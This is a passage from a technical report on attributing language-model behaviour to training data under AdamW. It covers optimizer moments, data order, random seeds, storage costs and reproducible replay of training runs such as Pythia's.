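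Liu and Li (2026), in *Finite-Horizon Input-Output Dynamics of Minibatch Perturbations in AdamW*, measured this delay by comparing pairs of runs that differed in the gradient at one step and used the same batches afterwards. In simple quadratic models, a change to the weights had its largest effect about 6 steps later, a change to the first moment about 16 steps later, and a change to the second moment about 26 steps later. Liu and Li also trained two small image classifiers and tried to predict which changes would have the largest effect within 12 steps. The effect after one step had rank correlations of only 0.55 and 0.57 with that maximum, while an estimate that carried each change through the weights and both moments reached 0.89 and 0.76.

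### AdamW-influence

SGD-influence tracks the gap dₜ between the weights of the actual run and those of a run without the training example z*. Deng and colleagues' AdamW-influence also tracks the gaps in the optimizer's two moments, Δmₜ and Δvₜ. It starts by removing z* from the batch gradient, because changing the weights directly, which is equivalent under SGD, would miss the effect of z* on the moments.

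The equations below leave out bias correction. Apart from the matrix product Hₜdₜ, every operation applies to each weight separately. At step s, with g* = ∇ℓ(z*, θₛ),

Δmₛ = −(1 − β₁) g*/b

Δvₛ ≈ −2(1 − β₂) gₛ g*/b.

At later steps the gradients of the two runs differ by about Hₜdₜ, as under SGD:

Δmₜ ≈ β₁Δmₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)Hₜdₜ

Δvₜ ≈ β₂Δvₜ₋₁ + 2(1 − β₂) gₜ Hₜdₜ.

From step s onward, the update turns the gaps in the moments into a gap in the weights:

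dₜ₊₁ ≈ (1 − ηₜλ)dₜ − ηₜ · [Δmₜ/(√vₜ + ε) − mₜΔvₜ/(2√vₜ(√vₜ + ε)²)].

The first term in the brackets is the missing push from the example, and the second is the change in the divisor. For weight A in the table above, the second term is a thousandth of the first at the step that uses the example, but it can last for hundreds of steps.

The calculation for AdamW needs the batch, the learning rate and both moments at every step, along with β₁, β₂, λ and ε. It takes about three times as much memory and compute as SGD-influence, which is already far too large to compute for every weight of a language model. Methods for SGD compress gradients by random projection, which mixes the weights together, but under AdamW each weight has its own divisor and can't be mixed with others. Deng and colleagues instead kept a random subset of the weights and, for language models, averaged the scores from ten such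 subsets. They also approximated the Hessian using the gradients of the batch. Their reported correlations therefore include the error from these approximations.

### Agreement with retraining

Deng and colleagues found that assuming the wrong optimizer caused the largest config-level error, the kind a fuller record can fix. They measured this error on models trained with AdamW by checking the formulas for the wrong optimizer and for AdamW against retraining.

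| Model | Learning rate | Rank correlation, AdamW formula | Rank correlation, SGD formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected image classifier | 10⁻³ | 0.205 | 0.075 |
| Small convolutional image classifier | 10⁻⁴ | 0.511 | 0.122 |
| GPT-2 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.734 | 0.372 |
| GPT-2 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.825 | 0.432 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.276 | 0.156 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.665 | 0.330 |

For both language models, the SGD formula had roughly half the correlation of the AdamW formula. The reverse test, which covered only the image classifiers, shows that this gap comes from matching the formula to the optimizer, not from the AdamW formula being better in general. When the fully connected classifier was trained with SGD at a learning rate of 10⁻³, the SGD formula had a correlation of 0.707 and the AdamW formula 0.047. For the convolutional classifier, the correlations were 0.808 and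 0.036.

The right formula still fails at high learning rates. At 10⁻², its correlation on the AdamW-trained fully connected classifier was 0.043. For Llama at 6 × 10⁻⁶, its correlation was 77 per cent higher than the SGD formula's, but at 0.276 it still indicates a poor ranking. These runs were also very short. The GPT-2 runs in the table took 48 steps, with three epochs over 512 blocks of text in batches of 32. In further runs with longer blocks, doubling the number of blocks increased the steps to 96 and cut the correlation from 0.672 to 0.327 at a rate of 10⁻⁴, but only from 0.810 to 0.785 at 10⁻⁵. Pretraining commonly combines peak rates of 10⁻⁴ or more with tens of thousands of steps, so saving every optimizer state would not by itself make attribution accurate across a whole pretraining run.

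Over the last few steps before the end of training, the AdamW formula ranked the examples in a batch almost perfectly at all three learning rates in that test. This agrees with the good results for short windows of training. The saved second moments also help to judge which scores to trust. Deng and colleagues derived an estimate of each example's linear-approximation error,

error at step t ∼ ηₜ · (‖dₜ‖²/√v̂ₜ + (Hₜdₜ)²/v̂ₜ),

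which they add up over the remaining steps. It had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the true error on the image classifiers, without any retraining.

Deng and colleagues also tested the formulas on data selection, fine-tuning Llama 3.2-1B on only the best-scoring half of each batch. Test perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 1.89 with the AdamW formula and 2.03 with the SGD formula.

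### In-run Data Shapley

Some methods avoid storing the moments by scoring examples while the model trains. The Shapley value, from game theory, is a participant's average contribution over all the groups it could join. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) applies it to each training step, treating the examples in the batch as the participants and dividing the change in query loss among them. To first order, an example's value equals its TracIn term for that step. The method adds the query to the training batch and obtains the gradient dot products from the same backward pass that trains the model. For GPT-2, this took little more time than ordinary training.

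The technique relies on the simple form of the SGD update, so Wang and colleagues recommend SGD as a proxy for Adam. The proxy can still be useful. After they removed all texts with negative values, about 16 per cent of the data, a retrained GPT-2 reached the same test loss in about 25 per cent fewer steps.

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, replaced the raw gradient with an approximate Adam update. Their abstract gives a correlation of about 0.11 between SGD-based scores and true contributions under Adam, but the corresponding experiment compares scores from two separate runs, one with SGD and one with Adam. It shows that an example's value depends on the optimizer, but doesn't measure the error from applying the SGD formula to an Adam run. To measure that error, they compared both formulas with the measured effect of single Adam steps within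 one run. The SGD formula had a correlation of 0.84 (0.74 in the paper's introduction), and the Adam formula exceeded 0.99. Using the SGD formula for an Adam run is thus much less harmful over a single step than the figure of 0.11 suggests. Deng and colleagues found lower correlations for the effect on the final model.

The Adam version also credits the current batch for the influence of earlier examples, which is questionable. Part of each update comes from the first moment, which earlier examples built up, but the method adds that part equally to the score of every example in the current batch. This doesn't change the ranking within a batch, but it makes scores from different steps hard to compare. The scores also leave out the effect of later training.

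In-run methods require the query to be chosen before training starts. Training discards the gradients of individual examples and most of the intermediate weights, so scoring a new query requires replaying the run with that query included at every step. Wang and colleagues suggest approximating the scores from saved checkpoints instead, but this is the TracInCP approach and has the same errors. A release can include in-run scores for the developer's benchmarks, but outsiders can't use them to derive scores for their own queries.

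### Schedules, configuration files and logs

Suppose the learning rate rises linearly to 3 × 10⁻⁴ over the first 2,000 steps (warmup) and then falls along a cosine curve to a tenth of that by step 100,000 (decay). At step 100 the rate is 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, so assuming the peak rate would overstate the direct effect of an example from that step by a factor of 20.

The rest of the schedule matters for the same example because weight decay multiplies dₜ by 1 − ηₜλ at every step. The learning rates in this run add up to about 16.5, so with λ = 0.1, weight decay alone shrinks an early change to e⁻¹·⁶⁵, or about 19 per cent, of its original size by the end. SOURCE needs only the average learning rate in each segment, but AdamW-influence and replay need the rate at every step.

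Even in a simple run, the stated learning rate may differ from the rate used. In Deng and colleagues' Llama experiment, 512 examples in batches of eight make 64 steps, but the warmup was set to last 100. According to these settings, the run ended during warmup, before reaching its stated learning rate.

Several other settings change the size of an example's effect:

- **Batch size.** The example's share of the average gradient is 1/b, so a run that doubles its batch size partway through halves the share of each later example. The record should also state whether the loss is an average over sequences or over tokens, since the two give short sequences different weights.

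- **Gradient clipping.** If the norm (length) of the batch gradient exceeds a limit c, the program multiplies the gradient by c/‖gₜ‖. With a limit of 1 and a norm of 5, every example in the batch enters the moments at a fifth of its size. If z* caused the large norm, removing it would also let the other examples in at full size. Deng and colleagues clipped gradients in the Llama runs, but their equations have no clipping term. This may account for some of the error if clipping was often active.

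- **Stage changes.** Developers often end pretraining with a different data mixture or a new learning-rate schedule. The record has to say whether the moments carried over or restarted at zero, because a restart erases whatever influence they still held. It also resets the count k in the bias correction. At 100 steps after a restart with β₂ = 0.999, using the step number of the whole run instead of k makes the computed update about 3.2 times too large.

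A training log records what happened during a run, which may differ from what the developer planned in the configuration file. The configuration file is enough to recover quantities that depend only on the step number, provided that the code is public and nobody intervened during the run.

| Quantity | Configuration file suffices if | Otherwise the log must give |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | a fixed function of the step sets it throughout | the rate at every step |
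| Batch size | it is constant or follows a fixed plan | the number of sequences at every step |
| β₁, β₂, λ, ε | they stay constant and the code shows the convention | each change and its step |
| Clipping factor | clipping is off | the gradient norm before clipping at every step |
| Stage changes | the switch happened at the planned step | the actual step and what restarted |
| Skipped updates | the code never skips an update | the number of each skipped step |

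If a run goes exactly as planned, only gradient clipping needs a log, because the gradient norm depends on the weights and the batch. Outsiders could recompute the norm only at steps whose weights are available. Runs in 16-bit arithmetic may also skip an update when a gradient overflows, which no one can predict from the configuration file. Restarts after a crash or a sudden rise in the loss cause more trouble, especially if the developer returns to an earlier checkpoint and changes the rate or leaves out some data. The log then contains two versions of the same steps and has to show which one led to the released model. Logging all of these values takes a few numbers per step, or a few megabytes for a run of 100,000 steps.

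### Substitutes for missing moments

Users who have the weights but not the optimizer moments can treat the run as if it had used SGD, which roughly halved the correlation for the two language models above. They can also try to rebuild the moments.

Some existing methods use the second moment alone. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), which introduced TrackStar, divides each gradient by the square root of the second moment from Adafactor, a memory-saving relative of Adam. This is mathematically equivalent to correcting for a simple estimate of the loss curvature that treats each weight separately, which gives some reason to think a fresh estimate could replace the saved one. A user could compute a fresh estimate by running the model at the checkpoint over a sample of the corpus and averaging the squared gradients. *Under the Influence* (2026),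 an evaluation of influence functions, follows Quirke and colleagues in omitting the optimizer's second moment from TrackStar, and keeps only TrackStar's other correction, computed from fresh gradients after compression. This gives a usable influence function, but it doesn't reconstruct the update that AdamW made.

A fresh estimate of AdamW's second moment can be too large if it squares the gradients of single examples. AdamW squares the average gradient of a batch, in which much of the random variation between examples cancels. If a weight's gradient has mean μ and variance σ² across examples, the expected square is μ² + σ² for one example but μ² + σ²/b for a batch of b. For example, suppose b = 1,024, one weight has μ = 0.01 and no variance, and another has μ = 0 and σ² = 0.1024. AdamW's second moment is about 0.0001 for both, so it divides their updates by about the same amount. The single-example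 estimate is 0.0001 for the first weight and 0.1024 for the second. Because the divisor is the square root of the second moment, the second weight's divisor becomes 32 times too large. Averaging gradients over batches of the original size before squaring them avoids this error.

The first moment is harder to replace because it depends on the particular batches just before the checkpoint. LESS, a method for selecting fine-tuning data, needs both moments. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which presents an attribution library, gives the formula. It adds an example's gradient to the stored moments as if it were the whole batch, applies bias correction and computes the resulting Adam update. This calculation requires the stored moments and the step count.

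If the data order is public, users could approximate the first moment by computing the gradients of the preceding batches at the saved weights. With β₁ = 0.9, the last 44 batches make up 99 per cent of it. Covering the same share of the second moment would take 90 batches at β₂ = 0.95 but about 4,600 at β₂ = 0.999. Because the weights changed during those steps, the error in both estimates would grow with the number of batches.

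Liu and Li built new moments by training language models from Pythia, an open model family, for another 500 AdamW updates before measuring anything. The models had 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters. For small changes to the gradient, their estimates then closely matched the measured effects over the next eight steps. For full-size changes, the median rank correlations were 0.71 to 0.83. These results show that rebuilt moments are good enough to study how a model responds to new batches, but not that they resemble the original ones. Rebuilding them also moves the weights by 500 steps. At β₂ = 0.999, 61 per cent of the second moment in an uninterrupted run would still come from gradients before those 500 steps.

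### Storage

Large models usually train with 16-bit weights for fast computation and a 32-bit master copy that accumulates small updates. Adding two 32-bit moments brings the total to 14 bytes per parameter.

| Part of the state | Bytes per parameter | One state, 7 billion parameters | 154 states, 12 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 2 | 14 GB | 3.7 TB |
| 32-bit master weights | 4 | 28 GB | 7.4 TB |
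| First moment | 4 | 28 GB | 7.4 TB |
| Second moment | 4 | 28 GB | 7.4 TB |
| Total | 14 | 98 GB | 25.9 TB |

A full state is seven times the size of the 16-bit weights that most users download. Its other parts, such as the step count and the random-number state, add very little.

Developers can leave out the 16-bit weights without losing anything if they are a rounded copy of the master weights. That reduces the state to 12 bytes per parameter, or 84 GB for the smaller model and about 22 TB for the 154 states of the larger one. Storing both moments in 16 bits would reduce it further to 8 bytes, or 56 GB and about 15 TB, but in the float16 format a squared gradient of 10⁻⁸ becomes zero, which leaves only ε in the divisor. The bfloat16 format covers nearly the same range as 32-bit numbers and rounds by at most about 0.4 per cent, which changes √v by about 0.2 per cent. This is probably harmless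 for influence formulas, whose other errors are far larger, though experiments would have to confirm it. Exact replay of the original run needs the unrounded moments.

As a compromise, developers could save storage by publishing only the second moment with some of the weight checkpoints. In bfloat16, it takes up 14 GB for a 7-billion-parameter model, as much as the 16-bit weights. Users could then scale gradients as the optimizer did at those checkpoints, but they could not resume the run.

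Other optimizers keep different states. *OptiSelect* (Fan, Abdollahpoorrostam and Jaggi, 2026) compared five optimizers for selecting data during pretraining. Lion uses only the sign of a running average of gradients, and Muon transforms a matrix of such averages for each layer, so neither needs a second moment. Sophia keeps an estimate of curvature, and AdEMAMix adds a second, slower average of the gradients. The formula that matched the optimizer did not always select data best, since AdamW-style scores also worked best for models trained with Muon. But *OptiSelect* measured how much selection improved training, not how well the scores predicted the effect of removing an example. To explain what an example did in a finished run, users need the state of the optimizer that the run used.

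## Random seeds and exact data order

A trajectory method can score a text at the right step only if the user knows which batch contained it. In the two-step example, swapping the two training examples reversed the sign of an effect. In a real run, a document passes through several stages between the corpus and the batch, and a small difference at any stage can move it to another step.

### From corpus to batch

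Tokenizing turns each document into a list of integers, and the developer usually stores these lists end to end in large files. The text alone doesn't determine the files, because developers may or may not put a separator token between documents, and each added token shifts every later sequence boundary. In the GitHub discussion *Batch Viewer* (prakharg24, 2023), a maintainer of Pythia wrote that its training data had such separators, but users who inspected the published tokens found none. The maintainer also explained that tokenizing had discarded the subset labels of the Pile, Pythia's training text collection, so users can't simply select its scientific papers, for example. OLMo-core's *Source code for olmo_core.data.utils*, part of the training library for the open OLMo models, includes a function that records where each document starts and ends in the token files.

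The next stage packs the tokens into sequences of fixed length. The simplest method joins all documents and cuts the stream at regular intervals, so a sequence may contain several documents and a document may span several sequences. OLMo-core's *Datasets and Data loading* describes alternatives, such as fitting whole documents together with little padding or interleaving pieces of different documents. GPT-NeoX, the library used to train Pythia, gives each sequence one extra token so that the last position has a target to predict, and starts the next sequence with that same token. With a length of 2,048, each sequence contains 2,049 tokens, but a new one starts every 2,048. Someone who cut the stream every 2,049 tokens would be off by a whole sequence after 2,048 sequences.

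A sequence can also be in a batch without contributing to the update. *OLMo numpy pipeline*, a guide to training on OLMo data with Google's MaxText library, describes a filter that sets the loss to zero for highly repetitive sequences. A user who left out the filter would assign influence to sequences that had none.

GPT-NeoX shuffles the data twice in EleutherAI's *gpt2_dataset.py* (2024). It first shuffles the documents with a random generator initialized from the seed. It then packs them into sequences in that order and shuffles the sequences with the same generator. Three arrays record the result: a document index, a sample index with the starting point of each sequence, and a shuffle index with the sequences' training order.

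NVIDIA's *datasets package* explains these arrays with an example of five documents, numbered 5 to 9, and sequences of 1,024 tokens. Counting starts at zero.

| Array | Part of its contents | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Document index | 8, 8, 9, 6, 7, 5, 8, … | order of the documents after the first shuffle |
| Sample index | sequence 3 starts at document 9; sequence 4 starts 300 tokens into document 5; sequence 5 starts 24 tokens into the next document | where the program cuts |
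| Shuffle index | 4, 0, 2, 6, 1, 9, 5, 8, 7, 3 | order of the sequences in training |

Document 5 has 1,300 tokens. The first 300 are at the end of sequence 3, and the other 1,000 are in sequence 4. The model trains on sequence 4 first and sequence 3 last. With two sequences per batch, it therefore trains on the last 1,000 tokens in the first of five steps and on the first 300 in the fifth. To score this copy of the document, a user has to add up its effects at both steps and separate them from the effects of the other documents in the same sequences.

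The example covers three epochs, and the program puts all three copies of each document into one list before shuffling, which is why document 8 appears twice before document 5 appears at all. If a developer mixes several datasets, NVIDIA's program takes each sequence from the dataset that is furthest below its intended share. An outsider needs the exact shares to reproduce that choice, but doesn't need a seed.

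OLMo-core uses a single shuffle. It goes through the token files in a listed order, numbers the sequences and shuffles the numbers. MaxText has its own sampler for the same data, in Google's *Source code for maxtext.input_pipeline.olmo_data_grain*. It computes each record from the seed, the shard (the part of the data that one host machine reads) and the step:

1. Combine the seed and the epoch number into a new number with a hash function, and start a random generator from it.
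2. Shuffle the numbers of all sequences.
3. Divide the shuffled list into equal blocks, one for each host.
4. Use the step and the batch size to find the host's position in its block, and return the sequence number there.

The result also depends on the number of hosts, because each host reads from a different part of the list. OLMo-core instead cuts the list into batches first, then divides each batch among the devices. The table shows the first batch of four from a shuffled list of twelve sequences.

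| Loader | Positions in the shuffled list |
|---|---|
| OLMo-core, 1, 2 or 4 devices | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| MaxText, 2 hosts | 1, 2, 7, 8 |
| MaxText, 4 hosts | 1, 4, 7, 10 |

The two loaders also seed their random number generators differently. OLMo-core's loader adds the epoch number to the seed (*Source code for olmo_core.data.data_loader*), while the other hashes the two together, so the same seed produces a different data order in each.

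Restarts are another source of error. OLMo-core saves the number of batches and tokens it has read, the seed, the epoch and a fingerprint of the dataset. If the fingerprint has changed at a restart, the program stops unless the user overrides the check. MaxText doesn't save its position in the data, but calculates it by multiplying the step number by the batch size. After 1,000 steps with 64 sequences per host, it continues at position 64,000. If the developer doubled the batch size at the restart, it would continue at position 128,000, and each host would skip 64,000 sequences.

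| Stage | What an outsider needs to name the sequences at a given step |
|---|---|
| Tokenizing | the token files, or the exact tokenizer and the rule for separators |
| Packing | the sequence length, the packing method, the position of each document and any filter |
| Shuffling | the resulting order, or everything needed to compute it again |
| Assignment to devices | the batch size, and the number of hosts if the batches depend on it |
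| Restart | the step and data position of each restart, and any change to the data or batch size |

### Three ways to publish the order

A developer can publish the tokenized corpus in the order training read it, so no one has to run the original shuffling code. In the version of Pythia's data published this way, item j of step k is sequence 1,024k + j, according to the maintainer. This takes a lot of storage. Pythia's 143,000 steps of 1,024 sequences take up about 600 GB at two bytes per token, and a run with a different order needs another full copy.

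An index file contains only the order of the sequences, so users also need the same token files, cut into sequences in the same way. EleutherAI's *Pile Preshuffled Seeds* provides index files for ten runs with different orders, at about 2.8 GB per run. OLMo-core writes such a file automatically, using four bytes per sequence. The OLMo data in MaxText's code has 724 million sequences of 8,192 tokens, so its index would be 2.9 GB, while the tokens take up about 24 TB.

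The third option is to publish the seed and the exact code. This takes almost no storage, but anyone who wants the data order has to reproduce every input to the shuffle.

| Change | What happens to the order |
|---|---|
| Sequence length | GPT-NeoX still puts the documents in the same order, but cuts them into a different number of sequences and shuffles those differently. |
| Batch size | The same sequences fall into different steps. Sequence 5,000 is in step 4 with batches of 1,024 and in step 9 with batches of 512. |
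| File list | In the OLMo loaders, swapping two files gives the same numbers to different texts. Leaving one out also changes the shuffle. |
| Library version | A new release may turn the same seed into a different shuffle. |

In GPT-NeoX, a larger batch size can change the data order more than the table suggests. If the larger batch makes the run need more sequences than one epoch provides, the program adds a second copy of every document before the first shuffle, which changes the order from the first step. In other loaders, the order depends on further settings, which in MosaicML's *Source code for streaming.base.dataset* include a node count, a shuffling algorithm and a shuffle block size.

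GPT-NeoX and OLMo-core both use the Python library NumPy, but they face different risks from changes in its version. For a decade, NumPy's developers promised that its random functions would return the same numbers for a given seed in every version (Kern, 2018, *NEP 19*). NumPy's *Compatibility policy* now limits that promise to RandomState, an older generator that the developers no longer modify even to fix bugs, with some caveats about different machines. GPT-NeoX uses RandomState, while OLMo-core uses the newer Generator, whose methods may change in any feature release. For Generator, the policy guarantees the underlying stream of random integers but not the shuffle that uses them. A GPT-NeoX seed is therefore more likely to remain usable, and an OLMo-core seed should be released with the NumPy version.

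Automatic checks catch only some of these changes. The fingerprint in Google's *Source code for maxtext.input_pipeline.olmo_data* covers the sequence length, the number format, the tokenizer's name, and the path and token count of each file. It doesn't cover the tokens, so replacing a file with another of the same length wouldn't change the fingerprint. Moving the files to another folder does change it, even though the data stays the same. Checksums of the file contents would avoid both problems.

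Even a correctly recorded seed can mislead. The names of EleutherAI's index files all include the seed 1234, although the files belong to ten different data orders. Running the same code on the same data with that seed could reproduce at most one of those orders.

An approximate data order may be enough for someone who only wants to train a similar model. *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*, a blog post about retraining one of the Pythia models, reports that the shuffling method and library versions affected the match with the original less than the number of parts into which the program divided each batch. This finding doesn't help a user who needs to know whether a particular text was in step 500 or step 50,000.

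An index file with checksummed token files is the best choice for most releases. The index file is small, and using it doesn't require rerunning the shuffle. The seed and code are still worth including so that users can rebuild the order and compare it with the index file.

### Seeds for initialization, shuffling and dropout

A configuration file may list a single seed even though training uses randomness for several purposes. For instance, NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_automodel.training.rng* (2025) has one function that seeds several libraries' random number generators with the same number. Readers need the code to tell which random choices a seed controls.

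The program uses the initialization seed only to draw the starting weights. A checkpoint from step 0 stores those weights, so it can replace the seed, and it still works if a later library version would draw different numbers from the same seed. Adam's moments start at zero, so they need no saved file.

The data order affects every step, and nothing equally simple can replace it. The weights at step 10,000 depend on the earlier batches, but no one can recover the list of batches from them. A user with the full training state from that step can continue training without knowing the earlier order, but to score a text from before that step, they still need to know when the run used it.

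Dropout also makes new random choices at every step. A gradient computed later without the same choices differs from the one used in training. The seed may not be enough to recover those choices if each device has its own random stream and the number of devices has changed. The random-number state saved in a full training state is enough to continue the same sequence of choices from the step where it was saved, given the same code and devices. A run without dropout doesn't need this information.

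### Data value embedding

Wang and colleagues' method, data value embedding, uses the exact order of a run to compute a vector e(z*) for each use of a training example. The vector combines everything in the SGD-influence formula except the gradient of the query loss, so it equals the example's own gradient multiplied by ηₛ/b and by all the later factors I − ηₜHₜ. The estimated effect on a query is the dot product of e(z*) and ∇ℓ(q, θₙ). The same vectors work for every query, whereas most unrolling methods need a new backward pass for each one.

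During training, the program records the gradient of every example, in compressed form, at the step that uses it, because a full gradient would be as large as the model. In each layer, the gradient is a product of the layer's inputs and the derivatives of the loss with respect to its outputs. Ordinary training already computes both, and the program compresses them by random projection before saving them. For a model with 410 million parameters trained on 1 per cent of the Pile, the resulting vectors took up 171 GB.

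After training, the program works backwards from the last step. It approximates the curvature of each batch by multiplying the stored gradients with themselves, bHₜ ≈ Σ ggᵀ, and therefore needs no intermediate weight checkpoints. A matrix M, which starts at zero, keeps track of the later steps. At each step s, the program does two things:

1. It computes the vector of every example in the batch from its gradient g: e = (ηₛ/b)(g − Mg).
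2. It updates the matrix for the step before: M ← M + Σ egᵀ.

Under this approximation, I − M at every point equals the product of the factors (I − ηH) from all later steps. If many later examples have gradients similar to g, Mg is large and cancels much of the example's own contribution.

The two-step run on x = 1 and x = 3 shows how the recursion works and where it can go wrong. The program starts with x = 3, where the gradient is −2.5 and the learning rate is 0.1, so e = −0.25 and M = −0.25 · −2.5 = 0.625. For x = 1, where the gradient is −1 and the rate is 0.5, it then gives e = 0.5 · (−1 + 0.625) = −0.1875. The true change in the final weight was −0.45. The two differ because the squared gradient, 6.25, is a poor estimate of the true curvature, 1. The approximation is better suited to the loss that language models use, but it still causes error there.

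Wang and colleagues tested the scores on a small image classifier trained with plain SGD. They retrained it repeatedly, leaving out one example each time and keeping the batch order fixed. The scores had a high rank correlation with the true effects, while influence function scores had a very weak one. Computing the vectors was about 16 times faster than running LoGRA, an efficient version of influence functions, because LoGRA must recompute every training gradient on the final model.

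Wang and colleagues found early and late data to be most influential in their own copy of Pythia-410M, trained on 1 per cent of the Pile. They didn't analyse the released Pythia run. They measured the average influence of each batch on the final model's validation loss, divided by the learning rate at that step. This value went through three phases.

| Phase | Influence on the final model | Explanation by Wang and colleagues |
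|---|---|---|
| A brief period at the start | very high | Gradients are large at first and then shrink quickly, so later training removes less of the effect. |
| A long period in the early and middle part | low | Gradients shrink only slowly, and many later texts teach the model similar things. |
| The later part | rising until the end | Less training follows to weaken the effect. |

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the timing of data selection matters by choosing batches to match the validation data during only some periods of training. Selecting data in the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000 worked almost as well as selecting it throughout. Selecting data only in the first 2,000 steps, less than 4 per cent of training, achieved about half the improvement. These results support the finding that early and late data matter most, and they don't depend on the influence scores being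 accurate.

The curve needs more caution. Dividing by the learning rate makes batches comparable but hides the effect of the schedule. A batch actually has less influence when the rate is low, as it usually is during warmup and at the end of training. The method also uses the SGD formula in place of Adam's, so it ignores Adam's moments. The released Pythia models trained for much longer, so their phases may have different lengths.

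The same text can also rank differently as training continues. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 for three epochs on Wikipedia articles and used a training text about a military video game as the query. After the second and third epochs, the text's own copy in the training data ranked first, as expected. After the first epoch, a text about war history ranked above it. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the copy's position in the low-influence phase of that epoch.

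### Attribution without exact positions

Bae and colleagues point out that SOURCE doesn't need the exact step at which an example appeared. It averages over the steps in a segment, so the user only has to know which segment contained the example. Dividing Pythia's 143,000 steps into three equal segments gives about 47,667 steps each, so a rough record is enough to place most texts. The Hugging Face user pietrolesci has published Pythia's sequences in files of 1,000 steps each, which is far more precise than SOURCE requires. However, SOURCE can't distinguish between two identical texts in the same segment.

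## Replaying a run and checking its record

Rerunning training with the original seed, data order and code usually produces slightly different weights, because rounding errors differ between runs. These differences affect attribution methods that recompute parts of a run and limit how well outsiders can check whether a published record is true.

### Rounding and the order of addition

Training uses floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of significant digits, so almost every operation rounds its result. This means the order of additions can change the sum. For example, with three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

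A training step computes a huge number of sums, and the hardware setup determines how their terms are grouped. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao et al., 2026) describes how programs divide these sums. Under data parallelism, each GPU adds up the gradients for its share of the batch before the GPUs combine their totals. Gradient accumulation splits each share further, into micro-batches that the GPU processes one after another. Tensor parallelism splits the sums inside matrix multiplications, and context parallelism splits those inside attention. A batch of 1,024 sequences could be split into 64 groups of 16 on one cluster and 128 groups of 8 on another.

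Kernels, the small programs that carry out single operations on a GPU, also affect the grouping. Training software often picks the fastest of several kernels by timing them, and the choice can differ between runs. Some kernels let parallel threads add to a shared total in whatever order they finish, so even repeating a run on the same machine can give a different result.

Using different hardware introduces further differences, which Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) had to remove one by one in *OPEN-1B*. A chip can multiply and add in one instruction, which rounds once, or in two, which round twice. Apple's GPUs replace extremely small numbers with zero, while NVIDIA's keep them by default. The same seed also produces different random numbers on a CPU, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU.

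Low-precision formats make training more sensitive to changes such as the number of GPUs. Rhyner and colleagues split an 8-billion-parameter model across four GPUs instead of two and changed nothing else. This changed 18 times as many of the model's predicted tokens in the 4-bit format MXFP4 as in 16-bit bfloat16. Repeating a run on two GPUs reproduced it bit for bit.

### What to record

A release must include more than seeds and data order if others are to repeat the run's arithmetic. The checklist in AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility* covers most of the first three items below.

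- The number and type of devices, and how the program divided the model and each batch among them, including the micro-batch size.
- The exact versions of the code and libraries, preferably as a container image.
- The complete configuration and environment variables, including whether deterministic mode was on and automatic kernel selection was off.
- Every change to these settings during the run, with its step number.
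- A hash of the training state at regular steps. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any bit changes, so users can find where a replay first departs from the original.

A training run can be nondeterministic even if its configuration file has a deterministic setting turned on. AMD warns that its deterministic setting doesn't affect some kernels written for the DeepSeek-V4 model, and that two of them made repeated runs differ. Developers can check whether a run is deterministic by running a short stretch of it twice and comparing hashes.

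Long training runs often change partway through. *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText* (Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that lost three quarters of its hardware around step 1.05 million and continued on the rest. PyTorch's *Bringing Elastically Deterministic Data Loading to TorchTitan with Zephon* (2026) describes how data loaders can keep the batches the same through such a change, but the sums over those batches may still round differently.

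Several training systems offer bit-exact replay under different conditions. The costs below come from Rhyner and colleagues' comparison and are relative to ordinary training.

| System | What can change without changing the bits | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|
| Megatron Core | nothing, since it repeats only the same setup | 2% |
| EasyScale | the number of data-parallel GPUs | under 1%, but 236% across GPU types |
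| RepOps, used for Open-1B | the type of processor or GPU | 420–580% |
| CertiSum | the GPU maker and all three kinds of parallelism | 12–60% for larger inputs, up to 77% for smaller ones |

CertiSum works only for MXFP4 training, and its exactness tests lasted 200 steps. Open-1B is a complete 1.6-billion-parameter model trained on 400 billion tokens. Its developers published the data, the code, a checkpoint every 100 steps and a hash for every step. They trained it in 8-bit arithmetic to save time, and its final loss was about 0.2 higher than that of an ordinary 16-bit run.

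Exact repetition on the developer's own setup takes far fewer resources, and large developers already use it. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), DeepSeek-V4's training software is deterministic from end to end. Developers have to choose a deterministic system before training starts, so replays of older runs are only approximate.

### Replaying Pythia from step 0

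The blog post *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining* describes an approximate replay, which its author ran to test whether pythia-2.8b-deduped was trained on the wrong data. Pythia's training text, the Pile, has a standard version and a deduplicated version without repeated documents. The model should have been trained on the deduplicated version, but researchers suspected it was trained on the standard one.

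The author started from the published weights at step 0, trained on each version in turn and measured which run stayed closer to the published checkpoints. Weight files alone are enough for this only at step 0, because Adam's moments are zero there. EleutherAI confirmed which software versions had trained the original. The author did not have access to the 64 A100 GPUs used for the original run, so used 8 or 16 A40s, or 8 A100s with more memory.

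None of the replays matched bit for bit, so the author used two measures of similarity between the published weights θ and the replayed weights θ′:

cosine similarity = θ · θ′ / (‖θ‖ ‖θ′‖)

L2 distance = ‖θ − θ′‖.

The two vectors have a cosine similarity of 1 if they point in the same direction, but an L2 distance of 0 only if they are identical. In the original run, each GPU processed its 16 sequences at once, without gradient accumulation. The author had fewer GPUs and had to accumulate gradients over 8 to 32 micro-batches.

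| A40 GPUs | Sequences per micro-batch | Micro-batches per GPU | Distance, standard Pile | Distance, deduplicated Pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8 | 8 | 2.36 | 2.63 |
| 8 | 8 | 16 | 2.72 | 3.00 |
| 8 | 4 | 32 | 3.75 | 3.93 |
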